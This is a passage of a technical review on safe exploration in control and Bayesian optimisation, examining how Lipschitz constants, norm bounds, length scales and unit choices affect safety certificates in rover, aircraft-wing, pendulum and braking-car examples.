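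They tested the algorithm on real height maps of Mars, over an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill and a crater. The rover they had in mind can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 degrees for caution, which allows a rise of 0.47 m between neighbouring cells one metre apart. The simulated rover was not given the heights beforehand. Each method ran for 525 rounds or until the rover first attempted an unsafe move.

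A rover with no slope limit and one that moved at random both crossed the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. A rover that respected the limit but didn't check for a way back soon reached a place with no safe route to its next target. Another did both, but always measured where it was most uncertain, even if nothing it found there could enlarge the certified region. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area. The full algorithm chose measuring points that might enlarge the region and explored over 80 percent of the ground that the rover could safely reach.

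Units cause no difficulty in this problem. The safety value is the height difference between neighbouring cells, and both it and distance on the map are measured in metres. L is therefore a pure number, which stays the same if someone converts the whole map to feet. Nobody has to decide how much a metre north should count against a metre east. L limits how much the height difference can change between places a metre apart, whereas a bound on the height itself would limit the slope of the ground.

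The theorem uses L to certify new ground, but in the simulation Turchetta and colleagues certified ground directly from a statistical model of the heights and used L only to pick promising places to measure. A wrong L could have slowed the rover but could not have endangered it, because its safety depended on the statistical model, which contains its own distance.

### Length scales as a choice of metric

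The model is a Gaussian process. For every input it gives a best estimate of an unknown function and an uncertainty, which is small near the measured inputs and grows with distance from them. The length scale sets how far a measurement remains informative. With several inputs, the user can choose a length scale ℓ for each, and the model then depends on the differences between two inputs only through

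r = √[(Δx₁/ℓ₁)² + … + (Δxₙ/ℓₙ)²].

Dividing each coordinate difference by a length scale ℓ gives a weighted norm with weights 1/ℓ. Someone who sets length scales of 2 m and 30 K has decided that a difference of 2 m counts as much as a difference of 30 K.

Turchetta and colleagues used a length scale of 14.5 m and a typical height variation of 10 m. For their type of model, these imply a typical slope of about 0.89, or 42 degrees, before the rover has measured anything, which is a cautious starting point for a rover with a limit of 25 degrees. If someone recorded the positions in kilometres but left the length scale at 14.5, the typical slope would be 0.0009, and the model would treat nearly all unmeasured ground as level. Turchetta and colleagues write that they had to tune such settings to get both safety and satisfactory exploration, but a rover on unknown ground would need the right settings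 from the start.

One length scale can serve both directions on a map, but the inputs used to tune a machine may have different units. A controller, for example, may have one gain that multiplies an error in position and another that multiplies an error in speed. Engineers and researchers have used SafeOpt and related methods for robot controllers, deep brain stimulation and a particle accelerator, where the inputs need not share a unit.

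*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* rescales every setting so that its allowed range runs from 0 to 1, then uses a length scale of 0.1 in most tests. A tenth of one setting's range therefore counts as much as a tenth of any other's. If an engineer allows a gain to vary from 0 to 10, its length scale is 1 in the original units. If the engineer raises the upper limit to 100 as a precaution, the length scale becomes 10, which amounts to assuming that the machine responds ten times more gradually to the same change in gain.

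### The norm bound and what rescaling does to it

SafeOpt's uncertainty is valid only if the norm of the unknown safety function is also at most B, a bound the user has to supply. The norm is a number that grows with the function's size and with how sharply it varies relative to the length scales. The length scales and the type of model define a family of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, in which every function has such a norm.

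B does much the same work as L. In the most common type of model, the squared-exponential one, the correlation between two inputs is e^(−r²/2). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives, for every function with norm at most B,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B · √(2 − 2e^(−r²/2)) ≤ B · r.

So B is a valid Lipschitz constant for the weighted distance r. With a single input, B/ℓ is a valid Lipschitz constant for the ordinary distance. For example, a norm bound B of 10 and a length scale ℓ of 2 m limit the slope to 5 per metre.

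If someone converts the inputs and the length scales together, r doesn't change and B remains valid. If they convert only the inputs, the same physical function gets a different norm. Take a bump of height 1 with the formula e^(−x²/2), where x is in metres. For a length scale of ℓ metres, the square of its norm works out as

1 / (ℓ · √(2 − ℓ²))

as long as ℓ is below √2, and beyond that the norm is infinite. At ℓ = 1 the norm is 1. Suppose the program keeps a length scale of 1 while the positions change to millimetres. The length scale is then really a thousandth of a metre, and the norm is 26.6, so an assumed bound of 1 is false. If the positions change to kilometres, the length scale is really 1,000 m and no finite bound is true.

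A length scale that is too short makes the model apply each measurement only to its immediate surroundings, which mostly slows exploration. One that is too long makes it apply measurements far beyond where they are valid. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports tests of both errors, using a rougher type of model for which the norm stays finite but still changes. With a length scale four times too long, which results from dividing the inputs by four without adjusting the length scale, 12.57 percent of all runs tried something unsafe. (The paper also reports 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000, or 9.43 percent, for the worst test function. The worst function's rate can't be below the average, so one of the figures must be wrong.) With a length scale five times too short, performance suffered more, but the paper mentions no unsafe runs.

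### Safety when the norm bound is wrong

SafeOpt computes its lower bound on safety as the model's best estimate minus β times the model's uncertainty. In the valid version, β is B plus a term for noise. If B is too small, the interval around the estimate is too narrow, so the true function can fall below it and the algorithm may certify unsafe inputs as safe.

According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, all known implementations had replaced the valid β with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. The paper compares this shortcut with valid and invalid norm bounds on 100 random functions, each with a true norm of 10. Each method ran 10,000 times per function, with 20 measurements per run, and the versions with a norm bound were meant to have a failure rate of at most 1 percent. "Performance" is how far the best setting found lies above the safety threshold, as a share of the largest possible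 margin.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

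The safety guarantee applies to each function separately. With an assumed norm of 2.5, the average failure rate is below 1 percent, which looks acceptable, but on the worst function the rate was 13 times the guaranteed limit. An engineer with one machine doesn't know whether it resembles the average function or the worst. Assuming a norm of 20, twice the correct value, causes no unsafe runs, but more than two thirds of the runs never start.

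A careful engineer would therefore need a fairly accurate B, and the paper finds no way to get one. Mathematicians have many formulas for the norm, but none turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. It isn't even clear what a very conservative guess would be.

### Relying on L alone

The Lipschitz-only method in the last row of the table separates safety from the statistical model. It needs L and a bound E on the size of the measurement noise. After measuring a value y at one input, it certifies every input at distance d for which

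y − E − L · d ≥ h,

where h is again the safety threshold. This is the same rule as before, with y − E as the lower bound on the measured value, but here it holds with certainty and not just with high probability. The Gaussian process only decides which certified input to try next, so a poor length scale can waste measurements but can't cause harm.

The good results depend on a good L. The experimenters knew the test functions, so they could calculate each one's steepest slope numerically and set L 10 percent higher. The tests therefore show how the method performs when L is right, but not when it is too small. Each function also had only one input, so there were no weights to choose. With several inputs, the user has to supply a distance as well as L. The method explored well in the tests, but it has not been proven to explore everything it safely could.

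Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest that L can come from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge each case. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, use both a norm bound and L. Their guarantees for a moving vehicle depend on the norm bound, and they use L to enlarge the certified region and speed up exploration. An L that is larger than necessary therefore only slows exploration, but one that is too small still adds unsafe states to the region.

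In their September 2026 paper, Murali and colleagues also take L as given, and they aim to make exploration fast enough for a rover's computer. They replace the Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, with a local average whose update takes the same time however many measurements there are. On a piece of Martian terrain, their exploration phase took 0.79 seconds and caused no violations, compared with 10.73 seconds and one violation for an earlier method with Gaussian processes. However, their method needs more measurements. They also report 1,979 certified states for their method and 674 for the earlier one, but they describe the terrain as a grid of 40 by 40 cells, which has only 1,600, so the comparison needs some correction.

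Here the safety value is the slope, with a limit of 29 degrees, and the algorithm counts distance in cells, so L is a change in slope per cell. Murali and colleagues set it to 0.08, the value they had used on an artificial grid with random safety values. This means the slope changes by at most 0.08 per metre if cells are one metre wide, but by at most 0.04 per metre if they are two metres wide. The rover came to no harm with this setting, but there is no particular reason why a value chosen for an artificial grid should fit Martian ground.

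The calculation uses L both to limit how far a certificate extends and to set a minimum uncertainty for the local average, since the cells in the average may differ from one another. On level ground, with the noise averaged out, an L of 0.08 gives a margin of 0.554 − 0.08 and a reach of 5.9 cells. Doubling L to 0.16 reduces the margin to 0.554 − 0.16 and the reach to 2.5 cells, less than half the original reach.

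### Estimating the bound from data

L is hard to measure. Apart from noise, the difference in safety between any two measured states, divided by the distance between them, never exceeds L. The largest ratio found so far is therefore only a lower bound on L, and using too low a value is dangerous. The true L may be higher because safety may change fastest on ground that the agent hasn't entered. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* adds that the measurements for such an estimate would themselves have to be safe, and it therefore rejects the approach wherever no failure is acceptable.

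Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object to the Lipschitz-only method because estimating L is "a delicate problem in itself". Its successor, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, repeats that L and the noise bound are both unknown and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. The objection is fair when L is estimated from data, but an engineer who knows the physics of a machine can sometimes work out how fast a quantity can change, and there is no comparable way to work out the norm.

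The successor paper keeps the norm and estimates it during exploration. After each measurement, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far, calculates their norms, discards some of the largest and uses the largest remaining norm as B. A statistical theorem determines how many it may discard, which is nearly 80 with the paper's settings. A neural network supplies a second estimate, and B may not fall below it. As measurements accumulate, the random functions resemble the true one more closely and B becomes tighter. The paper proves that, with 99 percent confidence, B is large enough with a probability of at least 90 percent.

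The proof assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution. In reality there is one fixed function, and nobody can sample from whatever produced it. The paper acknowledges this and says that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function. *PACSBO* instead assumed that the random functions' average norm is at least as large as the true norm. In a test with 200 artificial functions from the same family as the random ones, which favours the method, the estimate was too low for two. In a hardware test, the algorithm tuned two settings of a controller that balances a pendulum, and all 30 rounds were safe.

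The paper also estimates separate norms for small regions around the measured points, because functions often change most sharply in unsafe areas. Its example is a system that multiplies its state by a number a at every step. The state shrinks toward zero when a = 0.9999 and grows without limit when a = 1.0001. A bound that has to cover both safe and unsafe values of a will be far too strict for the safe ones.

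To extend certificates, the algorithm replaces L · d with B times a distance that depends on the length scale. The data can correct B, but the length scale remains the user's choice. The user also sets the relative weights of unlike settings through the ranges they allow.

### Whether exploration could do without continuity

In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Their agent doesn't know exactly what its actions do, but for each state and action it has a list of next states that it can't yet rule out. It may take an action only if it can continue safely forever from every state on the list. The state-action pairs that meet this condition form the feasible zone. The agent can try every pair in the zone and learn the true outcomes.

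Yang and colleagues prove that once the zone is as large as the current lists allow, the agent can enlarge it only by removing a possible outcome from the list for some pair outside it. Since all the agent's data come from inside the zone, it must use them to learn about pairs outside, and they conclude that this requires some form of continuity.

They argue for that last step but don't prove it, and other links are possible. A known physical formula with one unknown coefficient would let the agent predict outcomes outside the zone, even if the formula contained a jump. A mentor could also supply the missing information. Still, the agent needs some link, and their argument leaves open which distance a continuity assumption should use.

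Yang and colleagues chose a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, which limits how far apart the next states can be when the agent takes similar actions from two nearby states. In their first test, the agent pushes an object along a line. Position ranges from −20 to 20, speed from −15 to 15 and the push from −2 to 2, all in whole numbers. The true constant is 1.73, and they repeated the exploration with larger values.

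| Assumed L | Overestimate | Rounds of exploration | Share of the largest possible zone explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | none | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10% | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 15% | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 44% | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating L by 10 percent added two rounds of exploration, and overestimating it by 15 percent left almost the entire zone unexplored. In the control tests described earlier, doubling the constants raised the control cost by at most 34 percent, but those controllers worked from a fixed set of data. An exploring agent has to collect its data as it goes, and if the first round rules out too few outcomes, it can measure hardly anything new in the second. The size of the starting region, where the agent already knows the dynamics, matters for the same reason. With the correct L but a smaller starting region, the agent explored only 0.44 percent of the zone.

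The value 1.73 is the square root of 3, and it holds only if one unit of position counts as much as one unit of speed and one unit of push. Halving the unit of position, which doubles the number assigned to each position, raises the true constant to 2.45, and doubling the unit lowers it to 1.5. Either change is harmless if L changes with it. But using 2.45 in the original units overestimates the constant by 41 percent, and exploration would very probably stop almost at once.

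In a second test, with a pendulum, the agent explored about 52 percent of the largest possible zone. Yang and colleagues attribute the unexplored part either to a real limit on what the agent can safely learn or to the approximations in their algorithm. They placed the states and actions on a grid and measured distance in grid steps. One step is 0.05 radians of angle, 0.2 radians per second of angular velocity or one newton metre of torque, so the choice of grid also fixed the weights by making these three amounts count equally.

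When L is unknown, they advise starting with an overestimate and lowering it gradually until exploration gives a reasonable result, without going below the true value. It is hard to know when to stop. Measurements inside the zone can show that the estimate is too small if two outcomes there differ by more than it allows. But if the dynamics change fastest outside the zone, an accident may be the first sign that the estimate is too small.

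## An aircraft wing: normalising mixed quantities and using dimensionless ones

Yang and colleagues set the weight of an angle relative to an angular velocity by choosing the steps of a grid. Engineers more commonly divide each quantity by a typical value to make it dimensionless. A flexible aircraft wing is a good test of this method because its state mixes displacements, angles and velocities, and turbulence disturbs them all at once.

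### How the wing filter certifies an action

*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) controls a simulated wing that can move up and down (plunge) and rotate (pitch). The five components of its state are the plunge in metres, the pitch angle, the velocities of both, and the angle of a flap. The controller sends the flap a new command a thousand times per second, and the flap responds after 8 milliseconds.

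Before the wing flies, a slow optimising program uses a full model of the wing to find which commands keep the state within its limits, for many starting states and gusts. A learning algorithm then picks the best of these commands. This produces a database of safe transitions, each consisting of a state x̄, a command ū and a next state x̄⁺ within the limits.

In flight there is no time for optimisation. When the wing reaches a state x that isn't in the database, the controller averages the commands stored for nearby states, giving more weight to the nearer ones. Nobody has tested this averaged command u, so a filter must certify it before use. Let T be the time step of 0.001 s, and let Lₓ and Lᵤ bound how fast the wing's rate of change can vary with the state and with the command. Then

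‖next state − x̄⁺‖ ≤ (1 + T · Lₓ) · ‖x − x̄‖ + T · Lᵤ · ‖u − ū‖.

The two states start a certain distance apart. During one step, the difference between their rates of change can add at most T · Lₓ times that distance, and the difference between the commands can add at most the last term. If the total is smaller than the distance from x̄⁺ to the nearest limit, the command is safe. Otherwise the controller uses a conservative default command or retrains on the current state. (The inequality assumes the same gust in both cases, although the controller doesn't measure gusts in flight.)

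The norm has to combine lengths in metres, angles in radians and velocities into one number. To estimate the constants, Kostelac and colleagues use a weighted norm that divides each component by its typical magnitude.

They ran 1,000 ten-second simulations, with turbulence in the first five seconds. The table compares their combined design with each of its two parts used alone. The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing. The last column gives the median change in the flap command as a share of the largest change allowed.

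| Controller | Largest plunge | Plunge settles in | Largest angle of attack | Angle settles in | Flap activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising program alone | 8.0 mm | 2.47 s | 2.28° | 0.83 s | 0.62% |
| Learning alone | 8.1 mm | 3.77 s | 2.18° | 2.73 s | 100% |
| Combined, with filter | 6.9 mm | 2.02 s | 1.73° | 0.98 s | 3.43% |

The combined design kept the wing steadiest in turbulence and moved the flap far less than the learning algorithm did alone. But these figures describe the whole design, and the results do not include how many commands the filter rejected or how many limits the wing exceeded. They therefore give little evidence about whether the certificates are correct.

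### Typical size and dangerous size

Dividing plunge and pitch angle each by a typical magnitude removes the units but still sets their relative weight, since a typical plunge now counts as much as a typical pitch angle.

This rate depends on which conditions count as typical. With the combined controller, the root-mean-square plunge velocity was 0.0348 m/s over the whole run and 0.0092 m/s after the gusts. The corresponding pitch rates were 0.1422 and 0.0196 rad/s. If an engineer uses these as the typical magnitudes, 1 rad/s counts as much as 0.24 m/s when the data include the turbulence, and as much as 0.47 m/s when they come only from calm air.

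Typical magnitudes are a useful but unreliable guide to danger. Engineers try to keep dangerous quantities within narrow ranges, so small changes may matter in a quantity that hardly varies. But a quantity may also hardly vary because nothing disturbs it, and a dangerous one can vary widely because nobody can control it.

The method can mislead. In normal flight, a wing's tip deflects about 0.5 m and the wing twists about 2°. Suppose the risk rises by 0.04 per metre of deflection and by 0.1 per degree of twist. The controller has two stored states to learn from. State A has the same deflection as the current state, but its twist differs by 1°. State B has the same twist, but its deflection differs by 0.5 m.

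The normalised distance is 0.5 to A and 1 to B, so weighting by inverse distance gives A's command two thirds of the weight. But the risk at A differs from the current risk by 0.1, and the risk at B by only 0.02. So B is the better guide, yet the controller mostly follows A. Recalculating the Lipschitz constant L doesn't help, because L doesn't affect which neighbour is nearer.

Normalising also makes the certified ball smaller than necessary. In normalised units L is 0.201, so a tolerance of 0.1 certifies changes of up to 0.25 m or 1.0°, although a deflection of 2.5 m alone would have been acceptable. The certificate is true, but weights matched to the slopes would cover five times the area. The useful scales are 2.5 m and 1°, because either change alone would reach the tolerance, but records of normal flight don't contain these scales.

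### Checking each component against its own limit

The wing's limits apply to single components, such as a greatest plunge or a greatest pitch angle. In practice, therefore, Kostelac and colleagues replace the single inequality with one for each component i:

(1 + T · Lᵢ) · |xᵢ − x̄ᵢ| + T · Lᵤ · ‖u − ū‖ ≤ mᵢ,

where the margin mᵢ is the distance from the stored next state to the nearest limit on that component. The plunge has a margin in metres and the pitch a margin in radians, and nobody has to compare the two.

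This check also amounts to a distance. Divide each predicted deviation by its margin, take the largest of the resulting numbers, and require it to be at most 1. The scale for each component is then the room left before its limit, which has more to do with danger than its usual size. (Separate limits do miss dangers that depend on two components together, as when a car's speed is safe far from a wall and fatal close to it.)

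However, the formula leaves out the effects of one component on another, because the bound for component i includes only that component's own deviation and a term for the command. That can't be right for the plunge, whose rate of change is the plunge velocity. If two states have the same plunge and the same command but their plunge velocities differ by 0.05 m/s, their plunges differ by 0.05 mm after a millisecond, yet the formula gives a bound of zero for the plunge.

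The gap is more serious when a difference in plunge leads to a difference in velocity. Suppose the wing is stiff enough that each metre of plunge adds 400 m/s² of acceleration back towards the middle, which makes it swing about three times per second. If two states have equal velocities but their plunges differ by 5 mm, their velocities will differ by 0.002 m/s one millisecond later, yet the bound for the velocity is again zero. If the margin is 0.001 m/s, the filter can approve a command that takes the wing past its limit.

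The calculation includes the cross-effects, but in the wrong place. To estimate Lᵢ, Kostelac and colleagues change component i very slightly and measure how much the rates of change of all components respond. The effect of plunge on velocity therefore raises the constant for plunge, which multiplies the deviation in plunge and loosens the plunge bound, but it is missing from the velocity bound, where it belongs. The units also don't match unless every state is first divided by its typical magnitude, because the formula otherwise adds a pure number to a length in metres. Finally, the slope measured at the current state can be smaller than the steepest slope between that state and the stored one.

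A full version needs a matrix of constants. Write Fᵢ(x) for component i of the next state when the command is fixed, and let Lᵢⱼ be the greatest rate at which Fᵢ can change with component j. To get from x̄ to x, change one component at a time. Changing component j alters Fᵢ by at most Lᵢⱼ · |xⱼ − x̄ⱼ|, so the whole move alters it by at most

Lᵢ₁ · |x₁ − x̄₁| + … + Lᵢₙ · |xₙ − x̄ₙ|,

provided that the constants also hold at the states in between. Lᵢⱼ has the unit of component i over the unit of component j. Every product is therefore in the unit of component i, and the sum is legitimate. For the stiff wing, ignoring damping, the constants for plunge and plunge velocity are as follows.

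| | Per metre of plunge | Per m/s of plunge velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Next plunge | 1 | 0.001 s |
| Next plunge velocity | 0.4 per second | 1 |

Multiplying the entry of 0.4 per second by 5 mm gives the 0.002 m/s that the published bound omits. Recording the plunge in millimetres changes the entry to 0.0004 m/s per millimetre, but the product is still 0.002 m/s. Any change of units converts the entries without changing the set of certified states.

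A full matrix requires 25 constants for the wing's five components, and five more for their responses to the command. Strong and colleagues' controller did better with a full matrix than with a uniform constant, but someone has to know or estimate each entry. The result still depends on the coordinates. An engineer who describes the wing by the heights of its front and rear edges, instead of by plunge and pitch, gets a different matrix and will in general certify different states.

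### The Buckingham pi theorem

Typical magnitudes come from records of how a machine has behaved, but an engineer can also take the scales from constants such as the machine's length, its mass and the gravity acting on it. A dimensionless group is a product of powers of physical quantities whose units cancel. According to the Buckingham pi theorem of 1914, any relation among n physical quantities that holds in every system of units can be rewritten as a relation among n − k dimensionless groups, where k is the number of independent units involved.

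*Towards fully covariant machine learning* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a weight dropped from a height. The mass m, height h, gravitational acceleration g and falling time t involve kilograms, metres and seconds, so they form only one independent dimensionless group, t · √(g/h). A relation among these quantities can only fix the value of that group, so t is a constant times √(h/g) and doesn't depend on the mass. Finding the constant, √2, takes a physical law or a measurement.

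The theorem works because people can choose any units. If m is the unit of mass, h the unit of length and √(h/g) the unit of time, then m, h and g all equal 1, so the falling time has no variables left to depend on. In general, k of the quantities can serve as units, and the remaining n − k become pure numbers.

For the wing, the airspeed V is a natural scale for velocities. The formula that Kostelac and colleagues use for the angle of attack divides the plunge velocity v by V and adds the result to an angle. At an airspeed of 20 m/s, a plunge velocity of 0.35 m/s therefore changes the angle of attack as much as one degree of pitch. The physics determines this conversion factor between velocity and angle, so nobody has to choose one.

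This exchange rate applies only to the angle of attack. The formula doesn't include the plunge itself, which has its own safety limit. The pi theorem shows only that v/V has no unit, so the rate has to come from aerodynamics, which establishes that v/V adds to the pitch angle with a factor of one.

### Learning from dimensionless groups

An earlier paper, *Dimensionless machine learning* (Villar, Yao and colleagues, 2022), built the theorem into learning algorithms. The user lists the units of every input as powers of base units such as metres and seconds. A program solves linear equations to find products of powers of the inputs whose units cancel, and the learning algorithm receives only these products. It predicts a pure number, which the program multiplies by a combination of the inputs that has the output's unit. This gives the method a property called units equivariance, which means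 that changing the units of the inputs changes the output exactly as a correct conversion requires.

The method narrows the search. In one test, Villar and colleagues had an algorithm look for the formula for the energy of a weight swinging on a spring. Of the 187,500 candidate terms up to a fixed complexity, only 286 are dimensionless. With those 286 terms, the algorithm found the exact formula. When they added 500 random terms with units, the algorithm missed the formula and its squared error on new data was about ten times larger.

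They also predicted the motion of two weights joined by springs. On test data like the training data, the average relative error was 0.0055 with ordinary inputs and 0.0061 with dimensionless ones. They then multiplied every input whose units include kilograms by a common factor between 3 and 7. The ordinary method's error rose to 0.367, while the dimensionless method's was 0.0089 because its inputs hadn't changed. When they instead drew the masses, springs and lengths from wider ranges, the errors were 0.189 and 0.044.

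The method requires a complete list of the relevant quantities. Villar and colleagues show this with the radiation from a hot body, which depends on wavelength, temperature, the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant. Only one combination of these has the right unit. It fits well at long wavelengths but fails at short ones, because Planck's constant is missing from the list. In their 2023 paper, they let the program add one unknown constant with its own units, and the constant it found matches a combination involving Planck's constant. If a risk function leaves out a relevant quantity, it could fail in the same way, fitting well under familiar conditions and badly elsewhere.

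*Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem* (Girard, 2023) applies the theorem to controllers. If the dimensionless groups that describe two pendulum swing-up tasks have the same values, a controller for one pendulum can also swing up a heavier or longer one once its inputs and outputs are rescaled. The transfer is then exact, even for a controller that is only a table of numbers. If the groups differ, exact transfer is not guaranteed, although some differences have little effect. For example, a higher torque limit hardly affects a controller that rarely uses full torque.

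*Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard, 2025) tested this on a real pendulum. The three versions had masses of 0.74, 1.07 and 1.73 kg at distances of 0.31, 0.37 and 0.44 m from the pivot, with torque limits of 0.93, 1.6 and 3.1 newton metres. Each torque limit was about 0.41 times the torque needed to hold the pendulum level. A controller trained in simulation for the middle version transferred successfully to the other two after rescaling. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, rescaling also widened the range of body sizes that an existing controller could handle.

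In *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*, Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025) trained controllers on dimensionless groups from the start. These controllers balanced a pendulum, and a pole on a moving cart, over a wider range of masses and lengths than ordinary controllers, but they must be able to measure those masses and lengths. All of these experiments measured how well a controller performed its task, and none tested a bound on risk.

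### Unit-free distances that disagree

The pi theorem doesn't determine which groups to use. Girard points out that the choice isn't unique and that the engineer picks the base quantities arbitrarily. If u is a dimensionless group, its square, its reciprocal and its logarithm have no unit either, but they give different distances.

Pascoa and colleagues do this when they divide a robot's forward speed v by √(gL), where L here is a length of the robot. In their derivation for the cart, Charvet and colleagues use v²/(gL), the square of the same group. (They also print an angular speed multiplied by √(g/L), which still has a unit. The factor should be √(L/g).) The next table shows the distances from a state with u = 1, which is a speed of 3.13 m/s for a length of 1 m.

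| Coordinate | Distance to u = 0.5 | Distance to u = 1.4 | Distance to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 |
| u² | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1 |
| logarithm of u | 0.69 | 0.34 | infinite |

An agent at u = 1 would pick 1.4 as its nearest known state if it measured distance with the group or its logarithm, but 0.5 if it used the square. The square is proportional to kinetic energy, so it has the same infinite Lipschitz constant near standstill as in the car example, even though it is dimensionless. With the logarithm, standstill is infinitely far from every moving state, so an agent that starts at rest cannot certify any other state.

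The choice of base quantities has a similar effect on the distance that Pascoa and colleagues define between two control tasks, which is the Euclidean distance between the tasks' dimensionless groups. Suppose a task consists only of a pendulum's mass, its length, gravity and the torque limit. With mass, length and gravity as the base, the one remaining group is the torque limit divided by the torque of gravity. With torque, length and gravity as the base, it is the reciprocal of that ratio. Two pendulums with ratios of 0.1 and 0.2 are 0.1 apart with the first base and 5 apart with the second. Two with ratios of 1 and 2 are 1 apart with the first base and 0.5 apart with the second. Changing the base therefore changes the first pair's distance from a tenth of the second pair's to ten times it.

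Distance zero means the same thing in both versions, and exact transfer depends only on that. A Lipschitz guarantee must also bound how quickly risk can grow as the distance increases from zero.

### Two rules for avoiding fatal states

Even when every coordinate is a pure number, someone has to set the weights. Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016) set them by hand in experiments at Delft University of Technology, described in *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*. They divided the state space into tiles and had an agent use an uncertain model to predict which tiles each action might lead to over the next few steps. They compared two rules for choosing the action.

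The operative rule scores tiles by how safe the agent believes they are. A visited tile scores 1, a tile that the sensors show to be safe scores 0, an unknown tile scores −100 and a possibly fatal one scores −1,000,000. The agent picks the action with the best average score. Under the proximity rule, the agent favours actions whose predicted tiles are close to a tile it has already visited. Distance is measured as the number of tiles along each coordinate, multiplied by a weight.

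In the first task, a simulated quadrotor had to fly for 300 steps in a 10 by 10 metre room without hitting a wall. The proximity rule weighted position 5, speed 2 and heading 1, with higher weights for components that are harder to control. Given the tile sizes, half a metre in position counted as much as 0.3 m/s in speed or a quarter turn in heading. In the second task, an aircraft with an uncertain elevator (the control surface that pitches it up or down) had to stay within 80 feet of its starting altitude for 600 steps without stalling.

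| Task and rule | Runs completed | Average length of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, random actions | not given | 19 steps |
| Quadrotor, operative rule | 100% | 300 steps |
| Quadrotor, proximity rule | 44% | 161 steps |
| Elevator, random actions | not given | 60 steps |
| Elevator, operative rule | 15.7% | 154 steps |
| Elevator, proximity rule | 22% | 350 steps |

Mannucci and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the two machines respond. The quadrotor can turn away from a wall quickly, so looking a few steps ahead and avoiding tiles that seem dangerous is enough. The proximity rule made it repeat familiar manoeuvres. Sometimes it circled safely and explored almost nothing, and sometimes it drifted towards a wall too fast to reverse.

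An aircraft's elevator changes altitude only through a chain of effects, from pitch rate to angle of attack to flight path. The agent looked at most half a second ahead, and by the time the operative rule detected danger, it was often too late to act. The proximity rule did better because staying close to familiar states kept the aircraft from losing altitude quickly.

The comparison is limited evidence about distances, because only the proximity rule measures one and each task used only one set of weights. The number of runs isn't given, so chance may explain part of the gap between 15.7 and 22 percent. Tile size also influences the weights, as with Yang and colleagues' grid. In the elevator task, it depended on the ranges that the experimenters had to choose for pitch angle and pitch rate.

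A later study at Delft, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Applications*, combined the two rules and repeated both tasks. The combination beat one of the original rules in the quadrotor task and the other in the elevator task. The study recommends the combination when nobody knows beforehand how either rule will behave.

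## A car braking before a wall: trading position against velocity

Mannucci and colleagues chose by hand how much weight to give a change in speed relative to a change in position. For a car driving straight at a wall, mechanics determines this weighting, because a faster car needs more distance to stop.

### The stopping margin

Let x be the car's distance from the wall, v its speed towards the wall and a the greatest deceleration its brakes can produce. Full braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car travels v²/(2a) before it stops. It can still avoid the wall if the margin

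m = x − v²/(2a)

is positive. With a = 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m at 20 m/s and 90 m at 30 m/s.

The margin changes with speed at a rate of −v/a. One extra metre per second therefore reduces the margin by about 1 m at 5 m/s, 4 m at 20 m/s and 6 m at 30 m/s. A weighted norm converts speed to distance at the same rate at every speed, so it can be right at only one speed.

Suppose an engineer who has tested the car at 20 m/s treats each 1 m/s of speed as equivalent to 4 m of distance. At 30 m/s and 95 m from the wall, the car can stop with 5 m to spare. By the engineer's rate, it should still have 1 m to spare at 31 m/s. But it needs 96.1 m to stop from that speed, so it hits the wall at 3.3 m/s. A rate of 7 m per m/s would have prevented the crash, but at 5 m/s that rate is seven times too high.

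*Optimal Control Barrier Functions* (Beaver, 2024) derives the largest set of states from which a machine with limited force can satisfy a constraint forever. For a car at distance x from the wall, approaching at speed v with constant maximum deceleration a, this set is given by x ≥ v²/(2a). It therefore includes every state from which the car can still stop in time.

### A coordinate that keeps the constant finite

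The margin can serve as the safety value in the certification rule for exploring agents, with a threshold of zero. With position in metres, speed in metres per second and both weights set to one, the margin's Lipschitz constant is the supremum of √(1 + (v/a)²), which grows with the highest speed considered. If stopping distance s = v²/(2a) replaces speed as the second coordinate, the margin is x − s. Its slopes are 1 and −1 everywhere, so the Lipschitz constant is √2.

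| Highest speed considered | L in distance and speed | L in distance and stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 4.12 | 1.41 |
| 30 m/s | 6.08 | 1.41 |
| 60 m/s | 12.04 | 1.41 |
| no limit | infinite | 1.41 |

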